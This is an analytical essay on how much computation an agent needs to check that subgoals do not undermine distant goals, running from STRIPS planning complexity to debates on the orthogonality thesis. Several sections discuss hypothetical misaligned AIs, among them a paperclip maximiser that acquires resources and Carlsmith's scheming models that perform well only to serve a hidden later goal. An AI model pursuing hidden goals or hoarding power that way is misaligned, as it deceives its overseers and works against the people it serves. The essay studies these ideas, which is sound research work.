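# The computational cost of checking that local subgoals do not undermine distant goals

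## What a side-effect check is and how its cost is counted

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding a series of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Most long plans pass through intermediate goals, and a careless way of reaching one goal can ruin another. For example, a cook who fries fish first will have a dirty pan when it is time to make pancakes. A planner, whether a person or a program, therefore has to check that its steps do not undermine one another. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how much work this checking takes and how much of it a planner can safely skip.

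The distant goal is the outcome a plan ultimately serves, many steps away from the action being considered. A local subgoal is an aim the planner pursues only because it helps achieve the distant goal. A side effect is a change the planner makes while pursuing a subgoal that is not part of that subgoal, and it may harm or help other subgoals. A side-effect check is any computation the planner does to find out whether a way of achieving a subgoal harms other subgoals or the distant goal.

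That last definition is broad enough to cover both the forward check, in which the planner predicts an action's later consequences and compares them with the distant goal, and the work of obeying a standing constraint. A standing constraint is a rule, such as "wash each pan after use", that limits how the planner may pursue any subgoal, so the planner doesn't need to make the prediction.

### The planning model

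Most of the theory uses a model called STRIPS, after a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote in 1971. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed its simplest version. A problem consists of a finite set of conditions, each true or false; a set of actions; an initial state; and a goal, which lists conditions that must be true or false at the end. A state is just the set of conditions that are true at some moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can have any effect, and effects, which come as a list of conditions it makes true (the add list) and a list it makes false (the delete list). If the preconditions hold in state S, the next state is

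(S ∪ add list) \ delete list,

that is, S with the added conditions put in and the deleted ones taken out. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it succeeds if the state after the last action satisfies the goal.

The planner in this model knows the initial state completely, and its actions always work as described. Neither is true of real agents, but any difficulty that appears in this model will also appear in a richer model that contains it.

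Here, harm means that one action deletes a condition that a later action or the goal requires. Planning researchers call a step a "threat" if it could undo a condition that another step relies on.

### The Sussman anomaly

The standard example of a threat, named after Gerald Sussman, comes from the blocks world, a toy setting in which an agent stacks blocks on a table. Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973) presented HACKER, a program that wrote its own problem-solving procedures and improved with practice. In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Gupta and Nau (1992) credit the problem to Allen Brown.

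Three blocks start with C on A, and A and B on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Bylander's encoding needs 12 conditions, such as on(C,A) and clear(B), and 18 actions. For instance, moving A from the table to B has the preconditions clear(A), clear(B) and on(A,Table). The action adds on(A,B) and deletes on(A,Table) and clear(B).

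The goal has two parts, on(A,B) and on(B,C). The obvious approach is to treat them as local subgoals and achieve one after the other, but in either order the planner has to undo the first subgoal to achieve the second. If it starts with on(A,B), it moves C to the table and puts A on B, then has to take A off again before it can move B onto C. If it starts with on(B,C), it puts B on C in one move while C is still on A, then has to take B off C to free A and put it on B.

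Yet the problem can be solved in three moves, by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first and third moves serve on(A,B) and the second serves on(B,C), so the planner has to interleave work on the two subgoals. Course notes from the University of Illinois recommend this remedy.

The check is simple in the first failed attempt. Putting A on B deletes clear(B), and moving B onto C requires clear(B), so comparing what the first move deletes with what the second requires reveals the threat before any block moves. The threat in the second attempt is harder to detect. Putting B on C deletes clear(C), which the goal doesn't mention. The planner needs clear(C) only because C must come off A, and it can determine this only after working out how to free A. Some threats therefore can't be detected until the planner has filled in the details of a subgoal. According to slides from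 the University of Edinburgh, any planner needs some mechanism for detecting such conflicts, or its plans will be faulty or wasteful.

In the blocks world, missing a threat does little harm because every move is reversible, and the first attempt still reaches the tower in five moves. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2003) discusses Burton, a planner that controlled the main engine of NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft and also relied on reversibility. Its designers allowed only reversible actions and supplied an order for the subgoals. Burton could then achieve the subgoals one by one because "any side-effect can always be undone". If an action burns fuel or breaks something, missing a threat can make the plan impossible to complete.

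A standing constraint also avoids the anomaly. Gupta and Nau's stacking program puts a block on its target only when everything beneath the target is already in its final place, and it moves a block to the table if the goal does not put that block on another. These rules produce the three-move solution to Sussman's problem without any prediction.

### The vocabulary of computational cost

Theorists measure the computation a task requires by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. In planning, that size is the length of the written problem, which consists of the conditions, actions, initial state and goal.

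A method is polynomial if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Gupta and Nau's stacking program takes on the order of n³ steps for a problem of size n, so doubling the size multiplies the work by about eight. Theorists call a problem tractable if a polynomial method solves every instance of it. This includes problems whose best method takes n²⁰ steps, which is impractical for all but very small inputs.

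Exponential growth, as in 2ⁿ, multiplies the work by a constant factor each time the input grows by one unit. The work of planning can grow this way because n true-or-false conditions can combine into 2ⁿ states. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways and ten blocks in almost 59 million, though 110 conditions are enough to describe the ten. This is why Helmert (2009), in *AI Planning*, told his students that planning takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that they had not yet seen an algorithm polynomial in the length of the description.

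NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can verify in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for it would give polynomial methods for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Gupta and Nau proved that finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard. Finding some plan is easy, because the planner can put every block on the table and build the towers from the bottom up. The difficulty of finding the shortest plan comes from helpful side effects, not harmful ones. A single move may clear the way for several blocks at once, and the planner has to choose the best set of such moves. Whether any NP-hard problem has a polynomial method is the P versus NP question, which is still unsolved according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Computational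 Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains a machine-checked proof of the question's algebraic counterpart, which Anthropic published in November 2026.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Theorists believe they are harder than NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. Bylander showed that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan at all is PSPACE-complete. A program can keep memory use small by picking a halfway state, looking for a plan that reaches it and a plan that continues from it, and using the same memory for both searches. This can still take a long time, since the program may have to try every halfway state. Current work still builds on Bylander's results. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity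 of STRIPS₁¹*, note that nobody knows whether planning is NP-complete in the simple case where each action has just one precondition and one effect.

An undecidable problem is one for which no algorithm can give the right answer on every input, even with unlimited time and memory. David Chapman proved that planning is undecidable in a language richer than the simple STRIPS model. Later analysis, which Bylander summarises, traced the undecidability to an infinite supply of objects. If the list of conditions is finite, a program can run through all the states, so planning is decidable, though the search could take billions of years.

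All these labels describe the worst case, meaning the hardest instance of each size. A class of problems can be PSPACE-complete even if nearly all the instances met in practice are easy, and the Sussman anomaly is an easy instance from a class in which shortest plans are NP-hard to find. Bylander cites his own work, in which most planning problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about their distribution. Brafman and Domshlak report that many researchers expect real problems to have structure that a planner can exploit. Neither point shows that the problems a given agent faces are easy, since those don't come from a convenient distribution. On the usual assumptions, a worst-case result does rule out a method that is both fast and correct on every instance. Bylander boldly concluded from this that intractable theories cannot explain intelligence, because "no intelligent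 creature has the time" for the computations, but he exempted heuristics that solve most instances quickly.

### Four costs

"The cost of checking" can mean at least four things, and a theorem about one of them may settle nothing about the others.

Verifying one fully specified plan takes the least computation. The checker starts from the initial state, applies the actions in order, confirms each action's preconditions and compares the final state with the goal. Nebel and Backstrom observe in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation* that this takes polynomial time. It also reveals every relevant side effect, however remote. But the plan may be enormous. Gupta and Nau show that a blocks world with blocks of different sizes and limited table space can encode the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle whose shortest solution roughly doubles in length with each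 added disc. With a few dozen discs, even a single run through such a plan is infeasible.

A planner often has to check a plan before settling all its details, such as the order of the steps. Ten steps with no fixed order can be arranged in 3,628,800 sequences. Nebel and Backstrom proved that the planner need not check each sequence if every action has one fixed set of preconditions and effects. For each condition a step needs, the planner only has to confirm that the initial state or an earlier step supplies it, that no step that could come either before or after the step in question deletes it, and that if an earlier step deletes it, another restores it before it is needed. If every condition passes these tests, the plan works in every order it allows.

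Nebel and Backstrom's proof works only because it treats the plan as a whole. Predicting what holds after a single step, without assuming that the other steps can all go ahead, is NP-hard even for very simple actions. Checking the whole plan also becomes hard when an action's effects depend on circumstances, as in their example of a robot that recharges an almost empty battery but damages a full one. Verifying plans with such actions is co-NP-complete, which means roughly that it is as hard as showing that an NP problem has no solution. Nebel and Backstrom suggest that a planner might never create the complicated structures behind some of these hardness results. Another problem is checking subgoals whose steps the planner has not yet chosen. To handle these, some planners store summary information, a list of what each subplan may require and change.

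Finding a plan that passes is a different task from verifying one, and is PSPACE-complete in general. A planner can use very little computation on each candidate and still take exponential time when it has to reject exponentially many of them. We therefore can't infer from the intractability of planning that each check is slow, or from fast verification that a planner can avoid harm quickly.

Finally, the marginal checking cost is the extra computation caused by adding one goal to those already checked, or by replacing one distant goal with another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, argued in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* that this cost is small for any competent agent. In the blocks world it can be zero. Gupta and Nau showed how to add conditions to any solvable goal so that it fixes every block's position and every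 shortest plan for the enlarged goal is also a shortest plan for the original. In Sussman's problem, the added conditions are that C is on the table and nothing is on A. But the number of goals is a poor guide to the amount of computation, because a single goal can expand into many subgoals, as Bylander points out.

The timing of the replacement also matters. Two agents that plan for different goals from the start may need about the same amount of computation. An agent that already has a plan and then receives a new goal must either start afresh or adapt the old plan. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, found no provable gain in worst-case efficiency from reusing an old plan, and showed that reuse can be strictly harder than planning anew if the planner must keep as much of the old plan as possible.

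### Three proposed economies

Modular decomposition splits a problem into parts, plans each part separately, and checks only where the parts interact. Myopic planning chooses actions only by their immediate or near-term score. Bounded lookahead simulates a fixed number of future steps, called the lookahead depth, and ignores anything after them.

Each of these approaches can fail even on Sussman's three-block problem. Plans made separately for the two subgoals interfere with each other. A myopic planner that counts achieved subgoals will wrongly start by putting B on C, because that is the only first move that achieves a subgoal. With a lookahead depth of two, the right first move and the wrong one both lead to a best score of one subgoal, so the planner cannot distinguish them by score. At a depth of three, it finds the solution.

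We need both proof and observation to tell whether the shortcuts do better on problems that matter. Theorems identify classes of problems in which a shortcut is safe, or in which no shortcut can be. Experiments with planning programs measure the time that checking takes and saves, but only on the test problems that somebody chose. In chess, researchers can vary or estimate how far ahead programs and people look, and compare that with how well they play. Language-model agents often work without any explicit checking procedure, on tasks whose preconditions and effects nobody has written down, and their failures give some idea of the harm that unchecked side effects do outside the blocks world.

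## Arguments that the checks cost a competent agent little, and the replies

Yudkowsky's claim that checking takes little extra computation comes from a dispute about which goals an intelligent agent can have. In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, he argues that an agent of any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal. The standard example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The weak form of the thesis holds that such an agent could exist. The strong form adds that it need not be inefficient or strangely built. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for each paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips for the money, so he sees no reason why an agent that simply wants paperclips should have any.

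One objection is that an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be much better at getting them than an agent that wants them only to make paperclips. If only agents that are good at getting resources succeed in the real world, the paperclip makers will drop out. The objection works only if the paperclip maker has a large disadvantage, which could come from the computation it uses to check that each way of getting resources still leads to paperclips. Yudkowsky replies that this checking adds little to what any competent agent already does.

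### From paperclips to a controller

In Arbital's article on instrumental goals, Yudkowsky builds a chain of subgoals under U0, a score based on the number of paperclips in the universe and how long each one lasts. The first three are getting matter under control (W1), exploring the universe to find matter (W2), and building interstellar probes (W3). Much further down, the subgoals include gathering the materials for a probe in one place (W10) and laying the next 20 sets of rails for a cart of titanium (W20). The chain ends with moving the left controller upward (W25).

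Each subgoal carries the unstated condition that achieving it must not spoil the goals it serves. Some ways of achieving the unrestricted aim of getting matter under control, W1′, would leave the matter useless for paperclips, so the agent wants only the subset W1 for which the expected score, E[U0 | W1], is high. Likewise, it wants to explore without spoiling W1 or U0, and to build probes without spoiling W2, W1 or U0. By the time it moves the controller, it must avoid spoiling 25 aims. Yudkowsky gives each goal a single subgoal for simplicity, but a real plan would branch.

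He argues that any competent agent does this kind of checking constantly. Winning a game of Go, building a factory and crossing a room without tangling one's legs all require many small choices that don't conflict with each other or with the larger aim. An agent that only wants to acquire and hoard resources needs matter, probes, titanium and rails just as the paperclip maker does, and it also has to keep each of these subgoals from ruining the others. The only check it can skip is whether the matter can still become paperclips. Most of the thinking goes into how to build a probe or a factory at all, and both agents have to do that thinking.

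Predicting how every controller movement affects the number of paperclips in the universe would still take far too much computation. Yudkowsky expects that a "supermajority" of choices don't need this check, because some parts of a problem really are independent and an efficient planner exploits that. It can think about rails, for example, without thinking about what the titanium is for.

But an agent needs a side-effect check just to find out which choices are exempt, and in Sussman's problem the planner could not detect one of the threats until it had worked out the details of a subgoal. An agent might rely on experience or on a standing constraint, which settles the question once for many choices, but Yudkowsky doesn't describe a procedure. Even if the large majority of choices are exempt, the total computation spent on checks may still be high. Suppose, with made-up figures, that every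 choice takes one unit of computation and that one choice in a hundred also needs a check that takes 1,000 units. The checks then take up 91% of the computation.

Yudkowsky makes an exception for very broad searches. If the agent considers every possible way of getting rails laid, one option is to build an independent superintelligence whose only goal is to lay rails, which would achieve W20 but wreck every goal above it. An agent that searches so broadly has to check distant consequences, so it can skip those checks only while it keeps its options narrow. This is a problem for an argument about superintelligence, since we'd expect a very capable agent to come up with unusual options. Still, the rail-laying superintelligence would be as bad for the hoarder as for the paperclip maker. The exception weakens the claim that an agent can do without most checks, but it doesn't show that the computation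 needed for checking depends on the distant goal.

He also compares planning with chess. Historically, the most efficient chess programs have looked for the move that gives the best chance of winning, given the moves likely to follow. They have not been built from competing parts that bid for moves, with one protecting the queen and another controlling the centre whatever the consequences. This is a good reason to judge local aims by the distant one, but it is weaker evidence about how much computation the checks need, because a chess program has a short list of legal moves and none of them can affect anything outside the game. How far ahead programs actually look has to be measured.

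Yudkowsky grants that an agent will sometimes lack the computing power to notice a subtle harm. But he argues that the difference between acquiring resources to make paperclips and acquiring them whether or not they can become paperclips isn't subtle. A human can see it, so a superintelligence could see it using no more computation than a human brain, which he considers a trivial amount. That seems right for obvious errors, but it doesn't show how much computation an agent needs to catch harms that people would miss.

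### The supposed 5%

The last step of the argument concerns a more demanding goal than making paperclips. Yudkowsky calls it "fun-theoretic eudaimonia", which roughly means a future full of lives worth living. Such a goal might bear on almost everything the agent does. For instance, the agent might have to make sure that none of the computations it runs are sentient. Yudkowsky supposes that checks of this kind add 5% to the agent's computation and argues that the agent would simply accept this. If it delegates work to other agents, it could save the 5% by building ones that hoard resources, but those would never give the resources back, so it would be worse off for having built them.

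Yudkowsky assumed the 5% figure without measuring or deriving it, and his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. The agent should give up 20% or 50% too, as long as the helpers it gets in return still do more for its goal than the alternatives.

It is possible to work out when one more goal would cost about 5%, at least in a simple model. The following count is the present author's own arithmetic, not Yudkowsky's. Suppose an agent has n goals and checks every pair of them once for conflicts. That takes n(n − 1)/2 checks. One more goal has to be checked against each of the existing n, so the relative increase is

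n ÷ [n(n − 1)/2] = 2/(n − 1).

An agent with n = 41 goals already makes 820 checks, and a new goal adds 41, an increase of 5%. A distant goal added to the 25 subgoals in Yudkowsky's chain means 25 more checks on top of 300, or about 8%. With 401 goals, the increase is only 0.5%. Replacing one goal with another adds no checks, because the new goal's checks take the place of the old one's. These percentages are increases in checking alone. If checking takes up a fifth of the agent's computation, a 5% increase in checking raises total computation by 1%.

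The model's result fits Yudkowsky's intuition that a busy agent will hardly notice one more goal. However, the model assumes that all checks take the same amount of computation and that every conflict shows up in some pair of goals. Suppose three errands each use 40% of a tank of fuel. The agent can do any two of them on one tank, but not all three. If it had to check every combination of goals, each new goal would double the number of combinations, however many goals it already had. Keeping a running total of the fuel avoids checking every combination, and a standing constraint or a penalty on each use of fuel may do so too.

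The count is far too low for a goal that bears on every step, such as avoiding sentient computations. Suppose each of the 41 goals takes 1,000 steps, and every step involves some computation. Comparing the new goal with "build a probe" once isn't enough, because whether they conflict depends on which programs the agent uses to design, simulate and steer the probe. The agent has to check every step, so the new goal adds 41,000 checks instead of 41. That is 50 times the 820 checks it made before.

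In that case the number of other goals hardly matters. The overhead depends on how much computation a check takes compared with the step it examines. A check that takes a twentieth as much computation as the step adds 5%, while one that takes as much as the step doubles the total. Nobody can say which is closer to the truth, because there is no accepted test for whether a computation is sentient. The agent could reduce the computation each check takes by running only types of program it has already cleared, but it would lose whatever the excluded programs do better, and counting checks doesn't measure that loss. So Yudkowsky applied his 5% figure to the kind of goal for which a claim of small overhead is hardest to justify.

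### Paying for the checks in advance

Learning can reduce the computation an agent needs for each check. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Beren Millidge describes two ways of building an agent. The first is to keep its parts fully separate, with a world model that predicts consequences, a reward function that ranks them, and a planner that uses both to find the best plan. Designers can then replace the reward function without changing the other parts. The second way is to train a policy, which goes straight from a situation to an action, or a value function, which estimates how good a situation is. Policies and value functions don't have to simulate the future at each decision.

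Millidge argues that people build agents that act from a trained policy because full planning at every step takes far too much computation. Training amortises that computation, so the agent does it once and reuses the result. In an invented example, if planning takes 1,000 units of computation per decision, a trained policy takes 1, and training takes a million, then training saves computation overall after about 1,001 decisions. The agent loses flexibility, however, because a policy trained for one reward may do very badly on another. In the extreme case, training preserves only the information about the world that matters for the original reward, and the agent can't recover the rest when its goal changes.

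Millidge's argument answers a somewhat different question from Yudkowsky's. In a revised version of *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge separates orthogonality in design, the claim that engineers could build an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, the ability of a finished agent to switch between arbitrary goals. He argues only about the ability to switch. His argument doesn't imply that an agent trained from the start to make paperclips would need more computation than one trained from the start to hoard. If anything, amortisation supports Yudkowsky's position, because an agent that has learned safe habits no longer has to work out why they are safe.

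Millidge's argument challenges the idea that an agent can add one more target to the end of a chain. A trained policy may have no separate chain to extend, and the agent might have to relearn many of its habits. The argument also implies that an agent whose habits take little computation must fall back on planning, which takes much more, when the situation is new. Yudkowsky's example includes many new situations, such as building interstellar probes, for which nobody has learned habits.

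Richens, Everitt and Abel proved in *General agents need world models* (2025) that any agent able to generalise across goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. The more complex the goals or the better the performance, the more accurate the model has to be. Millidge counts storing information irrelevant to the current goal as a drawback of flexibility. The theorem implies that a general agent must store much of this information anyway, whether or not its designers gave it a separate world model. But a forward check also requires the agent to consult its model, and the theorem does not show that it can do so with little computation.

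Millidge thinks designs range from highly specialised agents to full separation, and that the important unknown is how steeply the required computation rises between them. One commenter suggested that large models trained on human text can already pursue any goal that a person might plausibly have. If so, switching among ordinary human goals may take little computation, while stranger goals would still take a lot.

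### Ten steps in ten thousand

*Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives one of the few numerical estimates of how much extra computation a model uses when it works from a distant goal. It compares models whose goal is to do well at their current task with models that do well only because it serves a later goal. The second kind needs some extra reasoning to get from the later goal to the local behaviour. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers and no loops that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input, where each step needs the result of the one before. If the extra reasoning takes at least ten steps, and the model starts on the task only afterwards, the reasoning uses about 0.1% of the available computation.

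Carlsmith calls this an "initial and hazy calculation". On his own assumptions, 0.1% is also closer to a minimum than to a central estimate, because he allows for more than ten steps of reasoning and fewer than 10,000 steps in total. Twenty steps out of 2,000 would be 1%. But the overhead could be lower if the model can do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or if it has a memory and can cache the conclusion that it should do the task well instead of deriving it again. Carlsmith points out that the cached conclusion takes up space too. Further training might even fix the conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it, so that the model would no longer be working from a distant goal.

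Caching helps only with conclusions that stay true. Carlsmith notes that a model may need to ask repeatedly whether circumstances now call for a different action, and he expects this to take more reasoning than the original derivation. Most side-effect checks need to be repeated in this way. For example, whether a new stretch of rail blocks the delivery of materials depends on where the materials are today. The 0.1% therefore covers deriving a local aim from the distant goal, but not checking each method the agent might use to achieve that aim.

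Carlsmith also considers whether purely instrumental motives make an agent worse at a task in ways that counting its reasoning steps would miss. He imagines two equally clever people stacking bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for a large sum, paid at the end, that he will spend on his real passion, paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the one who loves it, who may develop tastes and rules of thumb about bricks that the other lacks. But he admits that people get tired, want other things and discount distant rewards, and that none of this need apply to an AI. People with purely instrumental motives also often do very well. He finds the argument speculative and gives it little weight.

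The assumption of a fixed number of steps per input doesn't hold for current models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they act. Each token, or piece of a word, requires another run through the network, and the model can read what it has already written. With Carlsmith's limit of 10,000 serial steps per run, a model that writes 10,000 tokens could perform up to 100 million. A ten-step derivation done once would take up a ten-millionth of that total. Repeating it at every token would bring the share back to 0.1%, and using 100 of the tokens to write it out would make the share 1%. The written text also serves as a memory, so the model has less need to repeat the derivation. But a model that works for hours may take thousands of actions, many of which could require a new check. The share now depends mostly on how often the model reopens the question, which Carlsmith's calculation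 doesn't estimate.

### Small costs under competition

An agent that wants paperclips may be right to spend computation on checks and still lose to rivals that don't. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes an early version of this objection. It argues that an AI without the overhead of making useless paperclips would become better at existing than the others and eventually displace them. The overhead here is mainly the paperclips themselves, which use up metal and energy. Yudkowsky replies in Arbital that the agent can do scientific research "for now" and make its paperclips later. As long as it judges the benefits of waiting as well as anyone else could, it loses nothing in its day-to-day work. While it waits, it differs from its rivals only in what it has to compute.

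The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) addresses that remaining difference. Its author accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist but doubts that one would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. The essay describes a compute penalty for "thin" goals, which are simple and arbitrary targets such as paperclips. To keep such a goal, the agent has to preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of the world changes. It also has to keep treating the goal as final after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. While doing all this, it has to defend itself against competitors that pursue general capability directly.

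The translation cost is the most concrete part of this. Jessica Taylor had examined it earlier in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). An agent states its goal in terms of an ontology, the list of kinds of things that its world model contains. If the agent replaces everyday objects with quantum fields in its model, it needs a function f that turns a state s of the new model into a state of the old one. It can then score the new state as

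U_new(s) = U_old(f(s)).

Taylor finds the known ways of constructing f unsatisfying, though she would change her mind if somebody found a good one. She concludes that intelligence and goals don't separate cleanly, because greater intelligence changes the terms in which an agent expresses its goals.

An agent would have to find f once for each change of world model, which might be very hard, and compute f whenever it checks an action against the distant goal. If Yudkowsky is right that such checks are rare, computing f for them takes little computation overall, so the two disputes are connected. Rivals may not avoid this work either, because "resources", "control" and "capability" are also everyday concepts that a hoarder may have to translate. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* asserts that power-seeking agents deal more directly with what is really there, but neither demonstrates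 this nor estimates the difference.

Translation costs are relevant to Yudkowsky's argument, since he says on Arbital that special difficulties in continuing to pursue a goal would count against his thesis. The essay concedes that a paperclip maker can do science and gather computing power without valuing them for their own sake. The disagreement is about whether such an agent keeps its goal, and its place among its rivals, over many rounds of change.

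Even if the checks add only a little computation, the amount matters. Suppose, in another calculation that comes from neither side, that an agent's growth slows in proportion to its extra computation. An agent with a 5% handicap doubles 19 times while its rival doubles 20 times, so it ends up half as large. With a 0.1% handicap, it takes 1,000 doublings to fall behind by the same factor. Fewer than 270 doublings would turn one atom into as many as the observable universe contains, so the smaller handicap would never produce a gap of that size. Growth also depends on mining and construction, which extra thinking may barely slow down. But a slight lead could still decide a close race in which the winner takes everything.

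Some commenters on the essay objected that the orthogonality thesis concerns what a skilled designer could build, not what competition tends to produce. They accepted that competition favours some goals over others. This is a fair reading of the thesis, but it doesn't fully defend the argument about tractability, because Yudkowsky wrote that argument in answer to an objection about which agents survive in the real world. Another commenter denied that anyone thinks goals survive changes of world model without extra work, since the difficulty of preserving them is a central worry in AI alignment research. Yudkowsky himself allowed for some extra work, supposing an overhead of 5%.

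Another reply was that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after learning quantum mechanics. Someone else answered that losing a belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. The students seem to avoid the extra work by keeping their old concepts for everyday use alongside the new ones. An AI might be able to do the same, but it would have to maintain two models of the world.

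Other readers argued that selection doesn't reliably favour intelligence. Thinking uses energy, so competition also selects against unnecessary thinking, and ants do very well without much of it. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future and couldn't adapt if we changed their environment on a whim. But if small amounts of extra computation do matter, they matter whatever the computation is for. The winner might then be an agent that checks very little and spreads quickly, rather than the intelligence-loving agent the author expects. In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith discussed the related question of whether good values have built-in disadvantages in competition.

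The author thinks the crux is the possibility that one agent wins early and eliminates its rivals. Such an agent might keep a thin goal indefinitely because nothing could outcompete it. The author replies that holding on to power would still require great intelligence, since the agent would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it can't predict. That is plausible, but a paperclip maker would have every reason to develop that intelligence to protect its paperclips, and the reply does not show that it would have to give up making them.

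### What would count against each premise

The premise that competent agents constantly check their subgoals risks being true by definition. If "competent" just means that an agent's subgoals don't conflict, no observation could refute it. To test the premise, researchers would have to measure success and checking separately, on tasks where mistakes are irreversible. An agent that reliably avoided the traps without doing anything to tell harmful methods from harmless ones would count against it. Amortised checks would be hard to see in such a test, because the computation happened during training. Changing the environment so that a familiar action becomes harmful would help show whether the agent is still checking or only following a habit.

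Researchers could test whether most choices need no long-range check. They could take a long project that succeeded, replace individual choices with others that achieve the same local subgoal, and see how often the final result suffers. If it suffered often, that would cast doubt on Yudkowsky's claim that a supermajority of choices need no such check. They could then repeat the test with a wider range of alternatives. If a much larger share of these did harm, that would suggest that fewer choices can safely go unchecked as agents become more inventive.

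The claim that the distant goal hardly affects how much computation is needed is partly mathematical, and for the blocks world there is already a proof that some additions require no extra computation. For real tasks, one could give the same planner different distant goals that require similar factories and compare how much computation it uses. Large differences would count against Yudkowsky unless he could explain them by saying that the goals requiring more computation are less tractable. The strong thesis is only that an agent is as tractable as its goal. His example of the paying aliens suggests a test that avoids this problem. Researchers could assign a goal to a general model as a job and compare the computation it uses with that of a model trained to want the same thing. If the second model did consistently worse at equal capability, wanting the goal would add computation beyond what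 the difficulty of achieving it explains.

If an agent really does choose whatever best serves its goal, no experiment is needed to show that it would give up 5% for helpers that serve that goal. Whether trained systems choose this way is an open question, as is whether they could keep doing so under competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists findings that would count against its argument, including capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes of world model, and agents with rigid, narrow targets that routinely beat agents devoted to intelligence in complex environments. Neither finding would measure the compute penalty directly, because an agent might use a great deal of computation to keep its goal, or might lose the goal through an accident of training. A more direct test would make agents that differ only in their distant goals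 compete for the same resources, force them to revise their world models, and record how much computation each one spends on keeping its goal.

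## Proofs that checking is intractable in the general case

A planner that knows the initial state and exactly what each action does can check a fully ordered plan by simulating it, in time proportional to the plan's length. If each action involves at most four conditions, a plan of 1,000 steps takes a few thousand operations. But agents rarely have a fixed order, a known initial state and a full list of each action's effects all at once, and theorists have proved that checking can become much harder when one of these is missing.

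### Plans with open details

Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, studied partly settled plans. He wrote a planner, TWEAK, and proved it correct. A plan in TWEAK can leave the order of some steps open and can contain variables, as in "put A on x", where the planner hasn't yet chosen x. The number of ways to complete such a plan grows exponentially with its size.

TWEAK can still determine in polynomial time whether a condition will hold in every completion. Nebel and Backstrom later built on its method for their test of plans with unordered steps, but TWEAK also handles variables. For example, suppose one step takes tool x out of a van and a later step puts x back. A hammer that starts in the van will be there at the end, whichever tool x turns out to be.

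Chapman also gave a test for whether a condition holds in at least one completion. Other researchers later showed that this test can give false positives, and that deciding whether such a completion exists is NP-hard. So even with simple actions, confirming that every completion is safe can be much easier than finding out whether at least one is.

The fast test requires each action to have the same effects in every state. Chapman conceded that most domains don't fit this format, and his theorems suggest that no efficient general-purpose planner can use a richer one.

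Nebel and Backstrom illustrate the difficulty with a robot that starts in a hall with some coins and an almost empty battery. It has two errands, to go to room A, phone its master and return, and to go to room B, recharge and return. The plan fixes the order of steps within each errand but not between the errands, which leaves 20 ways to interleave the six steps. Only two of these work, those where the robot finishes one errand before starting the other. If it tries to go from the hall to room B while it is in room A, nothing happens, and it can end up back in the hall without having recharged.

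A planner can easily simulate 20 orders, but two errands of 20 steps each can be interleaved in about 138 billion. If the effects of steps depend on circumstances, validating such plans is co-NP-complete. One simulation of a bad order is enough to show that a plan is faulty, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove, for every good plan, that no bad order exists.

Nebel and Backstrom's hardness proof for predicting the result of a single step uses even simpler actions. It starts from an NP-complete puzzle that asks whether a traveller can get from one town to another on one-way roads without using both roads of any forbidden pair. Each road becomes an action that moves the traveller if they are at its starting point and otherwise does nothing. For each forbidden pair, the plan puts the action for the later road before the action for the earlier one, so a traveller who takes the earlier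 road has already missed the later one. Predicting whether the traveller could end up at the destination therefore means solving the puzzle. The construction depends on actions that fail without stopping the plan, so a planner that rejects any plan in which a step might fail avoids this particular difficulty.

### Finding a plan and ordering its subgoals

Bylander proved that finding a plan is PSPACE-complete by encoding the run of a Turing machine as a planning problem. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The problem's conditions record the symbol in each cell of the tape, the position of the machine's head, and the machine's internal state. Each step of the machine takes three actions, which in turn note the current symbol, overwrite it, and move the head. The planner can reach the goal only if the machine accepts its input.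 A planner that quickly solved every such problem could therefore quickly predict the outcome of any computation that fits in a polynomial amount of memory.

None of these actions has more than two preconditions or two effects. The planner knows the initial state, its actions never fail, and any plan will do, however long. So the difficulty doesn't come from uncertainty or from having to find the best plan.

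Much of the intractability comes from actions that interfere with one another. If actions only require conditions to be true and only make conditions true, no action can block another. The planner can then find a plan in polynomial time by applying actions until nothing new becomes true, skipping any that make true a condition the goal requires to be false. If actions only make conditions true but may require others to be false, the problem becomes NP-complete. Bylander's proof uses pairs of actions that each permanently block the other. The planner can easily check what an action blocks, but it may have to try exponentially many combinations of actions to find one that satisfies the whole goal.

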